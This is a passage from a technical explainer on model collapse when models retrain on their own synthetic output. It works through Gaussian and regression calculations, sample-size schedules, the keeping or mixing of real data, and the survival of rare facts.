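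Collapse is "averted" only by some measures of error, and even then the model can produce only one value. The KL divergence, which measures the information lost when the fitted curve stands in for the original, keeps growing exponentially as the curve narrows. With M = 100, it is about 130 nats at generation 500 for a run with the median variance and a mean 0.82σ from the truth. The Wasserstein distance stays finite because probability has to move only a limited distance to turn a narrow curve in roughly the right place into the original.

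### One run or the average of many

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* argues for judging a single run because a developer trains only one series of models. In the Gaussian loop with M = 100, the average variance across runs at generation 500 still equals the original variance, but in the median run the standard deviation has fallen to 8% of its original value. The average variance is therefore a poor guide to what a developer should expect. So is the average squared error, which depends on runs that a developer is unlikely to see.

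The average can still be useful to a developer deciding whether to retrain on generated data, because the developer can't know in advance which run will occur. Expected loss is the usual way to weigh a likely small harm against an unlikely large one, and a 1% chance that the mean ends more than 10σ away may matter more than the median. Rare runs are also likely to appear when many loops run in parallel. If 10,000 separate quantities went through the loop with M = 100, about eight would have more than 150 times their original variance at generation 500, and those eight would account for nearly all of the total squared error in the variances.

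These arguments support counting rare outcomes, but they do not require squared error. A developer could instead use the average absolute error of the mean, which stays finite, or the probability that the error exceeds some tolerance. Both measures include the bad runs, but neither is determined by a one-in-a-billion run.

The choice between the median and the average variance matters only once the number of generations is comparable to the sample size. With a million points per generation and ten generations, the two differ by about one part in 100,000. The fitted mean is then almost exactly normally distributed around the true mean, and the average formula describes ordinary runs well.

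## How fast the sample size must grow to prevent collapse

With a constant sample size M, each generation adds the same amount, σ²/M, to the variance of the fitted mean. Larger samples add less, so if the sample size grows fast enough, the total variance stays finite. Shumailov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the sample size must grow "superlinearly", and "perhaps quadratically", for the expected distance to stay finite, but their formula gives a more precise condition.

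### The exact condition

Let Sₜ be the sum of the reciprocals of all sample sizes so far:

Sₜ = 1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + … + 1/Mₜ

With the unbiased estimators, the variance of the fitted mean is σ² · Sₜ, so it stays bounded exactly when the sum over all generations is finite.

The same condition determines whether the spread shrinks to zero. The average standard deviation falls by a fraction of about 1/(4Mₜ) in round t. Over many rounds, it tends to zero if the sum of these fractions is infinite, and to a positive limit if the sum is finite.

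For large samples, Sₜ replaces t/M in the single-run formulas, so the median variance, for example, is about σ² · exp(−Sₜ). If the sample size grows so slowly that the sum is infinite, the loop collapses later than it would with a constant sample size but ends the same way, with no spread and a mean that typically lies 0.82σ from the truth.

"Superlinear" usually means that Mₜ/t grows without limit. The schedule t · ln t meets that definition but fails to prevent collapse, because the sum of 1/(t · ln t) grows like ln(ln t), which also increases without limit. The schedule t^(1+s) works for every s above 0, since its reciprocals add up to less than 1 + 1/s, so quadratic growth is more than enough. Even t · (ln t)², which eventually grows more slowly than any of these powers, is sufficient, so no single power of t separates the schedules that work from those that fail.

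Population geneticists had found this condition decades earlier. In their Wright–Fisher model, each generation is a random sample, with replacement, of the gene variants in the generation before. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares this to a language model that learns word frequencies from its predecessor's text, with words in place of gene variants. *Conditions for fixation of an allele in the density-dependent Wright–Fisher models* (Klebaner, 1988) states that when population size varies independently of genetic make-up, one variant eventually displaces all others if and only if the reciprocals of the population sizes sum to infinity.

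*Allelic Entropy and Times until Loss or Fixation of Neutral Polymorphisms* (Ferretti and Ribeca, 2023) proves a continuous-time version, with an integral in place of the sum. With linear or slower growth, all variety is lost. If the integral is finite, there is a positive probability that several variants survive forever. The paper defines "superlinear" growth as growth that makes the integral finite, and under that definition the claim about sample sizes is exactly right.

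### Comparing schedules

If generation t learns from c · t points, the variance of the fitted mean is about σ² · (ln t + 0.58)/c, which grows without limit but very slowly. The typical standard deviation shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/(2c)). Suppose each generation in the height example samples 100 more people than the one before, so c = 100. At generation 1,000, the median error of the fitted mean is 1.8 cm, compared with about 8 cm for a constant sample of 100, and the median standard deviation is still 9.6 cm. The standard deviation still shrinks toward zero, but it takes about 10⁶⁰ generations to halve.

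Doubling the sample size each generation gives a finite sum, 1/M · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2/M. The variance of the mean therefore never exceeds 2σ²/M, twice its value after the first fit. But ten generations use 1,023M samples, and each further generation needs more samples than all the previous ones together.

The next table compares six schedules that all start with M points. It gives the variance of the mean in units of σ²/M.

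| Sample size at generation t | Generation 10 | Generation 1,000 | Limit | Samples used over ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10 | 1,000 | infinite | 10M |
| M · t | 2.9 | 7.5 | infinite | 55M |
| M · t · ln t (from t = 2) | 2.6 | 3.7 | infinite | 103M |
| M · t^1.1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 66M |
| M · t² | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 385M |
| M · 2^(t−1) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1,023M |

Quadratic growth ends with less error than doubling because the early generations contribute most of the sum, and its second sample is four times the first instead of twice. Growing the sample size as t^1.1 prevents collapse, while t · ln t fails to prevent it in the limit. But t · ln t has the smaller error at generation 1,000, and its error becomes the larger one only at a generation number with more than 2,800 digits.

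### Beyond the Gaussian

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* extends the t^(1+s) schedule to other models with a fixed set of parameters. Its Theorem 3 makes two assumptions about the estimator. It must be unbiased, and large errors must be rare in a specific sense: whatever the true parameters are, a sample of n points gives an error of δ or more with probability at most

C₁ · exp(−C₂ · n^κ · δ^γ)

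where C₁, C₂, κ and γ are positive constants and κ is at least γ/2. This last requirement means roughly that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, as it does for the mean of a Gaussian with known variance, where κ = 1 and γ = 2.

Under these assumptions, suppose the sample size at generation t is n · t^(1+s), for any s above 0. The theorem implies that the probability of the parameters ending up at least δ from the truth after infinitely many generations goes to zero as the starting size n increases. This probability can still be positive for any given n.

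Sample sizes can grow more slowly when the estimator is unbiased, because its random steps partly cancel. If all the steps pointed the same way, their lengths would add up instead of their variances, and the sample size for the Gaussian mean would have to grow faster than t². Estimators with a substantial bias need sample sizes that grow faster than t^(1+s).

The theorem gives a sufficient condition and does not prove that slower growth fails. It also does not strictly cover the Gaussian loop with an unknown variance, because its constants must hold for all possible parameters at once, and the error of a fitted mean grows with σ, which has no upper limit. The result for that loop comes from the direct calculation with Sₜ.

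Xu, He and Cheng tested the schedule on three maximum-likelihood fits: the scale of a Gamma distribution with shape 2, the rate of an exponential distribution and the mean of a normal distribution. The fitted exponential rate is slightly too high on average, but the bias shrinks like 1/n, and a companion theorem shows that t^(1+s) still works. Each loop began with 100 real samples and ran for 2,000 generations. With a constant sample size, the average squared error kept growing for all three fits, and the probability of staying close to the true value approached 0. When the sample size grew as t^1.1, both levelled off, the probability at a value below 1.

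The error seems to level off partly because the sum converges so slowly. For the normal mean, the formula gives an average squared error of 0.07σ² at generation 2,000, only about 60% of its limit of 0.12σ². The error rises by just 5% between generations 1,000 and 2,000, which is hard to see on a plot. Under the constant schedule, it reaches 20σ² by generation 2,000. To keep the error this low, the growing schedule uses about 400 million synthetic points in total, compared with 200,000 for the constant one.

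### Growth limits the error without removing it

Shumailov and colleagues note that even when the sample size grows superlinearly, the expected distance from the original distribution is finite but still above zero. Larger samples in later generations can't correct the error of the first fit, which depends on the amount of real data. Even infinite synthetic samples would only preserve generation 1 exactly, including that error.

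The same limit applies to rare content. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of the M documents in the first sample, and each model estimates probabilities by counting. If every later sample also has M documents, the phrase eventually disappears with probability 1 − 1/M. If the sample size doubles each time, each occurrence leads to two in the next sample on average, and the chance that the phrase ever disappears is about 20%. A phrase that is missing from the first sample never appears in later ones, however fast the samples grow.

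A later model can still be better than the first by luck. In Theorem 5, Xu, He and Cheng calculate the probability of this when a loop re-estimates the mean of a Gaussian with known variance. The probability is below one half for any sample-size schedule. In one dimension, this is because the later steps are independent of the first error, so they move the mean away from the truth half the time. When they move it towards the truth, they sometimes overshoot so far that it ends up further away on the other side.

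In one dimension the theorem's formula reduces to

P(better) = (1/π) · arctan(2/√v)

where v is the sum of M₁/Mᵢ over generations 2 to t. With a constant sample size, the second generation beats the first 35% of the time, the tenth 19% and the thousandth 2%. With doubling, v never exceeds 1, so the chance stays above 35% forever. It doesn't depend on the amount of real data, because more real data shrinks the first error and the later steps by the same factor. In a simulation with a million repetitions, the curves for 100, 200 and 400 real samples lay on top of one another and matched the formula.

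More parameters make an improvement much less likely, because a random step in many dimensions rarely points towards the true values. If the mean has 100 independent coordinates of equal variance and the sample size stays constant, the second generation has less than one chance in 100,000 of being closer to the true mean than the first.

### A small number of generations

The summability condition applies to infinitely many generations, and no developer will train that many. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* version that their theory mostly concerns this limit, while their experiments cover few generations. They add that a model can diverge notably within a few generations, depending on the problem. In the Gaussian loop, such early divergence requires small samples.

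For a known number of generations T, a constant sample size works if it is large enough. Keeping the typical error of the mean within εσ requires T/ε² points per generation. For ten generations and a typical error of at most 0.01σ, that is 100,000 points per generation.

For a given total number of samples, a constant sample size also gives the lowest variance of the mean, because the sum of the reciprocals of the sample sizes is smallest when all the samples are equally large. Ten generations of doubling use 1,023M samples. If the first M are kept as the real data and the rest are divided equally among the other nine generations, the variance of the mean at generation 10 is 1.08σ²/M instead of 2.0σ²/M. Growing the sample size has an advantage only when the number of generations is unknown, because a constant size chosen for ten generations would be too small for a thousand.

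After the first generation, models produce all the samples, so the ever larger samples that Shumailov and colleagues say one must "collect" do not require more real data. Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), in *Model non-collapse*, point out that synthetic samples are much cheaper to produce. With 1,000 real points and 100,000 synthetic points in each of the next nine generations, the variance of the mean at generation 10 is only 9% higher than after the first fit. Generating the larger samples and training on them takes more computation. Real data remain scarce, and they set a minimum error that more computation cannot lower.

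### Learning from probabilities instead of samples

A developer with access to the old model can avoid some of the sampling noise through knowledge distillation, which trains a new model to match the old one's output probabilities. The equivalent in the Gaussian loop would be to copy μₜ and σₜ directly, which would stop the random walk.

Suppose a teacher language model gives a word a probability of 0.3 in some context. A student that estimates this probability from 100 sampled continuations is typically off by about 0.05. A student that sees the teacher's probabilities gets the exact number from a single occurrence of the context. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) credits Menon and colleagues with observing that training on the true probabilities makes the training objective less variable than training on sampled labels, and traces the reduction to the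 law of total variance. In a retraining loop, the teacher's probabilities count as the true ones because the teacher generates the data.

Distillation removes only the noise from sampling the next word in a given context. If the contexts come from text the teacher wrote, they are still a finite sample, and the student learns nothing directly about contexts outside that sample.

Developers often can't or don't use the full probabilities. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many interfaces to closed models do not expose them, and text collected from the web comes without any. Storing a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every position also takes a lot of space, so *Let the Data Decide* (2026) keeps only the most likely words at each position. This discards the tail of the distribution, which disappears first in model collapse. According to *Strong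 Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), most recent distillation of large language models uses text generated by the teacher, and a student trained on such text takes on the full sampling noise.

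## How old data and fresh real data hold the walk in place

The Gaussian loop collapses when each generation trains only on the newest synthetic sample. A developer can change this by keeping the old data, adding fresh real data in every round, or both. Keeping the old data makes each step of the fitted mean shorter than the last, so the mean stops wandering, but it doesn't return to the true value. Adding fresh real data pulls the mean back toward that value.

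### Keeping all the data

In the accumulate regime, generation t trains on t batches of M points, one of which is real. Its fitted mean is the average of the whole pool. The first t − 1 batches were the previous generation's training data, so their average is μₜ₋₁. The newest batch comes from a curve centred at μₜ₋₁, so its average is μₜ₋₁ + σₜ₋₁ · Zₜ/√M. Since the new batch makes up 1/t of the pool,

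μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + σₜ₋₁ · Zₜ / (t√M)

Each step has the same form as in the replace regime but is t times shorter, so its variance is t² times smaller. The average of σₜ² never exceeds σ², which gives

Var(μₜ) ≤ (σ²/M) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) < (π²/6) · σ²/M

The reciprocals of all the square numbers add up to π²/6, or about 1.645, so the error stays bounded when old data is kept. With samples of 100 people, the typical error of the mean height is 1 cm after the first fit and never exceeds 1.3 cm, however many generations follow. If each generation's data replaces the previous data instead, the typical error reaches 10 cm by generation 100.

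Kazdan and colleagues calculate the exact limits for a one-dimensional Gaussian whose variance estimator divides by the number of points in the pool. Round t multiplies the average variance by 1 − 1/(Mt²). As t goes to infinity,

E[σₜ²] → σ² · s and Var(μₜ) → σ² · (1 − s), with s = sin(π/√M) / (π/√M)

For M = 100, s is 0.984, so the average variance falls by 1.6% in total. The variance of the mean ends at 0.0164σ², just under the π²/6 bound. Dividing by one less than the number of points changes little, unlike in the replace regime, and the average variance then falls by 0.6%.

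The width of the curve also settles in individual runs, because its random changes shrink in proportion to 1/t. In the height example, the final standard deviation is typically off by about 0.9 cm, compared with 0.7 cm after the first fit.

Retaining the original real data keeps the error bounded but doesn't correct the error in the first fit. If the real sample averages 171 cm instead of the true 170, the retained data keep later fits near 171, because that is their own average.

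The factor π²/6 applies to batches of equal size. Turgeman and Tirer allow any sequence of batch sizes and prove that the variance of the mean stays between one and two times its value after the first fit. It approaches twice that value when many small synthetic batches are added. Large batches increase it less, because a large sample reproduces the current model accurately. If every generation adds 10,000 synthetic points to an original 100 real ones, the variance of the mean ends only 1.6% above its value after the first fit.

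### Beyond the Gaussian

Gerstgrasser and colleagues first derived the π²/6 bound for linear regression. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend it to logistic regression and to exponential families, a large class of models that includes the normal, Poisson, binomial and gamma distributions. They show that for large M the errors of successive generations follow the same Gaussian process in all these models. The variance of the fitted parameters at generation t is t times its value at generation 1 under replacement, and 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/t² times that value under accumulation. This sum stays below π²/6, so with accumulation the last model is at least as accurate as one trained on about 61% of the original real sample. The expected KL divergence grows by the same factors as the variance.

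This proof fixes the number of generations and lets the sample size go to infinity. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, object that the real share, 1/t, then stays fixed too, so the result doesn't show what happens as that share approaches zero. They prove a guarantee for finite samples instead. It covers models that maximum likelihood fits to an accumulating pool, where each generation adds M points. If

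M ≥ c · (ln T + 1)² · ln²(7dT/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ the parameters at generation T lie within

C · √(ln(4d/δ)/M)

of the true ones. Here d is the number of parameters, and c and C are constants that depend on the model. The error bound doesn't contain T, and the required sample size grows only with about the fourth power of ln T.

The proof resembles the Gaussian calculation. Each new batch moves the parameters by about 1/t times its sampling error, and these steps are uncorrelated, so their variances again add up to at most π²/6 times the first. A general model also has a remainder, because its likelihood isn't exactly quadratic, and the condition on M keeps that remainder small. Turgeman and Tirer note that for any fixed M, the condition fails once T is large enough, so the guarantee covers only a finite number of generations. The Gaussian bound holds for any number of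 generations.

Barzilai and Shamir's theorem needs several assumptions about the model, the most important being smoothness, which means that near the true parameters, the log-probability of a data point changes gradually as the parameters change. Another assumption limits how often a single data point can have an extreme effect on the fit. A Gaussian with known variance meets this assumption, but if the variance is unknown, the fit depends on squared values, whose tails are slightly too heavy for the theorem, so this case needs the exact calculation.

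Keeping the data is not enough without such assumptions. Barzilai and Shamir construct a model that maximum likelihood fits well to real data, but the fit can fail at generation 2, when half the training data are still real. The real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model matches this distribution when its parameter α is 0. A positive α moves some probability from values near 1 into the interval from 2 to 3, with part of it going into a spike that narrows extremely quickly as α rises.

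The largest of M real points falls slightly short of 1, so the first fit sets α to about 1/(2M). This is an excellent fit, but it gives each synthetic point about a 1/(4M) chance of landing between 2 and 3. In roughly one run in five, at least one of the M synthetic points lands there. The second fit can then greatly raise the likelihood by placing a very narrow spike on that point, which requires a large α and so takes the model far from the truth. A larger sample improves the first fit but doesn't make this outcome less likely.

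In this construction, the family of models depends on M. A second construction uses the same family for every sample size, and the number of generations before collapse can grow as slowly as ln(ln M). Barzilai and Shamir call both examples artificial because a tiny change in the parameters changes the model drastically. They think a counterexample without this property is unlikely to exist.

### A fixed training budget

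The accumulate-subsample regime trains each generation on only M random points from the growing pool. Kazdan and colleagues compared it with replacement and full accumulation in five settings, from Gaussians to small language models. The error under subsampling lay between those of the other two and usually levelled off. Dey and Donoho simulated a million runs of their limiting process and also saw a plateau, but could not tell whether the error converges or keeps growing slowly.

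For large M it converges, and the limit follows from the same kind of calculation. The fitted mean is now the average of the pool plus an error from using only M of the tM points. That error has variance (1 − 1/t) · σ²/M. The next synthetic batch inherits it, but the batch makes up only a small part of the pool, so the pool's average moves by a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the error. The variance of the pool's average converges to (π²/2 − 3) · σ²/M, and each fit adds its own error of about σ²/M. Together,

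Var(μₜ) → (π²/2 − 2) · σ²/M ≈ 2.9 σ²/M

The fixed budget therefore raises the final variance by less than a factor of two compared with training on everything.

A much slower effect remains if the variance estimator divides by M − 1. The models in the sequence have slightly different means, which widens the pool, and the average fitted variance grows roughly as t^(1/M). With M = 100, it rises by only about 12% by generation one million. Dividing by M removes this growth.

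### Fresh real data without the old data

A developer may be unable to keep old data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) gives the example of privacy rules, such as California's, that let users limit how long a platform retains their information. Even then, new real data may arrive in every round.

Suppose a fraction r of each batch of M points is fresh real data, the rest comes from the latest model, and the fit treats all points alike. The real points centre on μ and the synthetic ones on μₜ₋₁, so

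μₜ − μ = (1 − r) · (μₜ₋₁ − μ) + sampling error

where the sampling error has a variance of about σ²/M. Each round removes a fraction r of the existing error. If the fitted mean height is 171 cm and r is 0.1, the next fit centres on 170.9 cm. This pull towards a fixed value is called mean reversion. It grows stronger the further the mean has wandered, until it balances the new sampling error. The variance then stays the same from one round to the next:

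Var(μ∞) = σ² / (M · (1 − (1 − r)²))

For r = 0.1 this is 5.3σ²/M, roughly what the purely synthetic loop has after five generations. The loop with fresh data reaches 90% of that level by generation 11 and then stays near it. With 100 people per batch, ten of them real, the typical error of the mean settles at 2.3 cm.

Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves a version that doesn't assume a Gaussian. Each training point comes from the real source with probability a, and otherwise from the previous generation. The model converges to a single random point if a is zero, but with any positive a it keeps fluctuating, and its long-run average is exactly the real distribution. Borkar calls this "degeneration" rather than collapse because the samples are noisier than real data but correct on average.

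Being correct on average is a weak guarantee, however. A model that produces only one value at any given time, but whose value changes over the generations and follows the real distribution, also has the right average. A loop with very little real data behaves almost like this. For a Gaussian fit that divides by M, the average variance left in the model is approximately

σ² · 2rM / (1 + 2rM)

when r is small. With batches of 100 and one real point in 10,000, that is 2% of the original variance. Such a loop has nearly collapsed most of the time, although a is positive. The formula depends on rM, the number of real points per batch, and not on their share alone. One fresh real point per batch preserves about two thirds of the variance on average, whether the batch has a hundred points or a million.

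### Weighting real and synthetic data

If developers can tell real points from synthetic ones, they can give the real ones more weight. He and colleagues study a loop in which each generation receives n new real points and m synthetic points from the previous model, and nothing older. The fitted mean is w times the average of the real points plus 1 − w times the average of the synthetic ones. Its limiting variance is

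σ² · (w²/n + (1 − w)²/m) / (2w − w²)

The synthetic data are useful here because the previous model carries information from earlier real batches, which the developer no longer has. A small w preserves that information for longer, but lets more synthetic sampling error build up. Writing k for n/m, the best constant weight is

w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

and the variance is then w* · σ²/n. With equal numbers of real and synthetic points, w* is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

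The next table gives the limiting variance of the mean, in units of σ²/M, for three ways of using a batch of M points.

| Real share of the batch | Real points only | All points weighted equally | Best weighting | Best weight on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 9.6 | 0.10 |

Weighting all points equally is always better than discarding the synthetic ones, but it never reduces the variance by more than half. When real data are scarce, the optimal weighting reduces it much more. He et al. find the same optimal weight for generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, and for a method that assumes no particular shape for the distribution.

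He et al. prove that the average squared error of the fitted variance grows without limit if w, the weight on real data, is at most 1 − √((m − 1)/(m + 1)), or about 1/m. Each round multiplies the previous variance by (1 − w) · Q, where Q is the random factor from the purely synthetic loop. The average of Q² is (m + 1)/(m − 1), so for w at or below the threshold, the average square of this multiplier is at least 1 and the error keeps growing. As in the purely synthetic loop, rare runs with a very wide curve cause the growth. An ordinary run keeps a finite, positive spread because every round adds some real data.

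No constant weight brings the error to zero, because the influence of earlier real data fades with each generation. He and colleagues find that if each generation produces enough synthetic data, choosing the weight to suit the planned number of generations T makes the error fall roughly as (σ²/n) · ln T/T. A developer who kept all the real data would reach σ²/(nT).

### Unlabelled mixtures

Weighting requires labels, and text from the web usually has none. Turgeman and Tirer therefore analyse a loop that keeps all its data and adds a mixture of real and synthetic points in each round, without knowing which are which. Let rₜ be the real share of the batch added after generation t. When this batch joins the pool, it pulls the mean back by a fraction

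xₜ = rₜ · (size of the new batch) / (size of the pool including it)

which is the share of the whole pool that consists of newly added real data. Sampling error also enters, but its effect shrinks as the pool grows. The initial error shrinks by the product of all the factors 1 − xₜ, and this product goes to zero exactly when the sum of the xₜ is infinite. Turgeman and Tirer prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. If it holds, the fitted mean and variance converge to the true values, and the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance goes to zero. If it doesn't, none of the three converges.

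Any fixed real share above zero meets the condition, however small it is. With batches of equal size, xₜ is about rₜ/t, so a real share that shrinks can also be sufficient:

- With rₜ = 1/ln(t + 2), the sum grows like ln(ln t), which has no limit, so the error goes to zero.
- With rₜ = 1/√t, the sum is finite, so some error remains forever.

At generation 10,000, the first schedule still adds 11% real data and the second adds 1%. The second schedule fails even though its supply of real points grows without limit, reaching about 2M√t by generation t. If a developer could identify those points and train only on them, the error would go to zero. In the unlabelled pool, synthetic data dilutes them too much.

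Even a schedule that meets the condition can reduce the error very slowly. Under the first schedule, the typical error eventually falls in proportion to 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of generations, for example from a thousand to a million.

Turgeman and Tirer find that when a constant share r of each new batch is real, the error shrinks at a slower rate if r is below one half. The square of the initial error shrinks as t^(−2r), while the squared error from sampling later batches shrinks as 1/t, as it would with real data alone. The slower of the two determines the overall rate. If r is above one half, the mean squared error falls as 1/t, and synthetic data only make it larger by a constant factor. If r is below one half, it falls as t^(−2r). Halving the mean squared error then takes 32 times as much data at r = 0.1 and about 10¹⁵ times as much at r = 0.01, compared with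 twice as much when all the data are real.

Labels therefore become more valuable as the synthetic share grows. Turgeman and Tirer simulated a loop in which 5% to 10% of each new batch was real data. With a million points in the pool, the whole unlabelled pool estimated the mean only as well as about a thousandth of its real points would have alone.

The regimes lead to very different errors. The next table gives the variance of the fitted mean, in units of σ²/M, for batches of M points where M is large.

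| Training data of each generation | Generation 10 | Generation 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output | 10 | 1,000 | infinite |
| Latest model's output with 10% fresh real data | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random sample of M points from all data so far | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| All data so far, with no fresh real data | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| All data so far, with 10% real data in each new batch | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

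### When the real share shrinks

Turgeman and Tirer's result seems to conflict with *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, which proves that gradually reducing the share of real data "inevitably fails in the long run". The results differ because only one of them is for a training loop that keeps its old data.

If the loop discards old data, every round adds a sampling error of variance σ²/M, and only the fresh real data counteract it. For a small share rₜ that changes slowly, the variance of the mean stays close to σ²/(2rₜM), which goes to infinity if rₜ goes to zero, however slowly. If the loop keeps its data, later batches add less and less sampling error, so a smaller share of fresh real data can be enough. For example, the schedule rₜ = 1/ln(t + 2) succeeds when the loop keeps its data but fails when it discards them.

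The abstract of *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* describes mixing real data into each generation but doesn't specify what happens to older data. For the Gaussian, the paper's result can hold only if the loop discards the older data. If the loop keeps all its data, the error stays bounded under any schedule, even without fresh real data, and goes to zero under some shrinking schedules.

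The same work proves that, for a given total amount of real data, a constant share always outperforms a shrinking one. In a loop that discards old data, the influence of each real batch fades with each generation, so early real data contribute little to the final model. With 10% real data in each of 100 generations, the variance of the mean ends at 5.3σ²/M. If the share instead falls steadily from 20% to zero, the total is almost the same, but the variance ends at about 20σ²/M.

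## From one Gaussian to a model with billions of parameters

The Gaussian loop estimates only two numbers, so a sample of a million points leaves very little error. A large language model has billions of parameters, and a million tokens would leave nearly all of them undetermined. How fast such a model degrades depends on how much data it has per parameter and, for rare content, on how often each item occurs.

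### Data per parameter

Suppose a model has p parameters and is well specified, which means that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly. Maximum likelihood fits it to M points. For large M, the fitted parameters scatter around the true ones with covariance matrix I⁻¹/M. Here I is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly one data point constrains the parameters. The same matrix determines how much information a small parameter error δ loses:

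KL ≈ ½ · δᵀ I δ

If the data constrain some combination of parameters poorly, its error is large, but that error hardly changes the model's distribution. On average the two effects cancel exactly, and every parameter costs the same:

E[KL] ≈ ½ · trace(I · I⁻¹) / M = p/(2M)

For the Gaussian, p is 2, which gives the loss of 1/M nats per generation found earlier. In the replace regime, the errors of successive rounds are uncorrelated, so the loss after t generations is about t · p/(2M), as long as it stays small. If Dey and Donoho's result for exponential families carries over, the loss in the accumulate regime never exceeds about 1.645 · p/(2M).

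For a language model, the data points are tokens. A common rule of thumb for training with a fixed amount of compute is 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a generation loses at most about 0.025 nats per token, provided the formula's assumptions hold. A loss of that size raises perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict, by 2.5% per generation and 28% over ten. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, the loss is 0.0005 nats, and ten generations raise perplexity by 0.5%.

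Recent open models cover this whole range. The ratios below follow from the sizes and token counts that their developers have published.

| Model | Training tokens | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | p/(2M) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba, 2025) | 36 trillion | 33 billion | 1,100 | 0.0005 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, 2025) | 36 trillion | 235 billion | 150 | 0.003 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, 2026) | 28.5 trillion | 744 billion | 38 | 0.013 |
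| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 15.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 15 | 0.03 |

All but the first are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many separate blocks of parameters, called experts. All the parameters still count towards p. An expert that handles a tenth of the tokens learns from only a tenth of the data, but its errors also affect only a tenth of the tokens.

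The formula is only a guide for such models. Dependence between neighbouring tokens does no harm by itself, because a model that predicts each token as well as the preceding text allows makes uncorrelated errors on successive tokens. But if the model misses some of the dependence, for instance because a document is longer than it can take in at once, the errors from one document can all shift the parameters in the same direction. The effective value of M is then closer to the number of documents than the number of tokens, and the loss is higher.

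Other departures lower it. Many parameters of a large network are redundant, and a parameter that doesn't affect the output adds nothing to the loss. Developers also use regularisation, such as penalising large values or stopping training early, to keep the parameters from following the sample too closely. This reduces random scatter, but it can add a bias in the same direction in every generation.

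### Linear regression

In linear regression, the error that each generation adds has an explicit formula, which also holds for small samples. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, study a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of p inputs. The true value is also a weighted sum of the inputs, plus random noise of variance σ². The first generation estimates the weights from real data by least squares. It then labels a fresh set of inputs, adding its own noise, and the next generation estimates the weights from those labels. The inputs always come from the real distribution, and in the simplest version the noise variance stays at σ², so only the weights change from one generation to the next. This is a p-dimensional counterpart of the Gaussian loop with known variance.

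Suppose the first t − 1 generations each learn from M₀ points, and generation t learns from M. The test error is the average squared error of the predictions on real inputs, not counting the noise. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance it is

E_test ≈ σ² · p/(M − p) + (t − 1) · σ² · p/(M₀ − p)

The first term is the usual error of a model trained on real data. The second grows linearly with the number of generations. If all the samples have the same size, the total is t · σ² · p/(M − p), and dividing by 2σ² converts it to nats:

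t · p / (2(M − p))

With plenty of data, this is almost the same as t · p/(2M). At 20 data points per parameter, each generation adds 0.026 nats, compared with 0.025 under the simpler formula. At two points per parameter, it adds 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the amount added per generation goes to infinity as M approaches p.

One of the paper's simulations has 300 inputs and trains each earlier generation on 600 points. Each generation adds σ², the variance of the noise, to the test error. If the true weighted sum has a variance of 25σ², then after about 25 generations the model predicts worse than one that always answers zero.

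The second term doesn't depend on M, so unlimited data for the last model would remove only the first. With those data, the last model can at best recover its predecessor's weights. As M grows, the test error therefore levels off at a value set by the earlier generations.

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe also analyse ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In the variance of the final model's weights, the penalty replaces p with a smaller, effective number of parameters,

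p_eff = Σ (λⱼ/(λⱼ + κ))²

where λⱼ is the variance of the inputs in direction j and κ increases with the penalty. If 300 inputs have variances 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and κ is 0.01, the effective number is only about 7. A penalty chosen for real data can be too weak for synthetic data, however. The usual advice is to relax the penalty as the sample grows, and this lets more of the earlier generations' errors through. In one simulation the test error then rose as the final model received more data.

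A model with fewer training points than parameters degrades even if the labels contain no noise, because least squares cannot determine all the weights and sets the undetermined part to zero. If there are half as many points as parameters and each generation uses new inputs, each round halves the squared length of the weight vector on average, leaving about 0.1% after ten rounds. If all generations use the same inputs, the loss happens only once.

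The same paper trains small two-layer neural networks. When the first layer stays fixed, the test error grows linearly with the number of generations, as the theory predicts. When both layers learn, it grows almost quadratically. Squared distance grows linearly in a random walk and quadratically in a steady drift, so the almost quadratic growth may indicate a consistent bias that the regression formula doesn't include.

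### Why one sample size hides rare content

The average loss over all tokens gives rare content almost no weight. Suppose a model estimates the probabilities of different facts by counting how often each occurs in M samples. Each fact adds about 1/(2M) nats to the expected loss, whether it is common or rare. The estimated probability is typically off by 0.1% for a fact that occurs a million times and by about 100% for one that occurs about once, but the rarer fact comes up so seldom that it adds no more to the average loss.

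A rare fact can also disappear altogether. The next sample contains a fact that occurred n times about n times on average, and misses it with a probability of about exp(−n). For a model that only counts, such a loss is permanent, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* proves that a fact with n occurrences in the real data survives k rounds of resampling with probability

P(survival) ≥ 1 − exp(−n · gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ)

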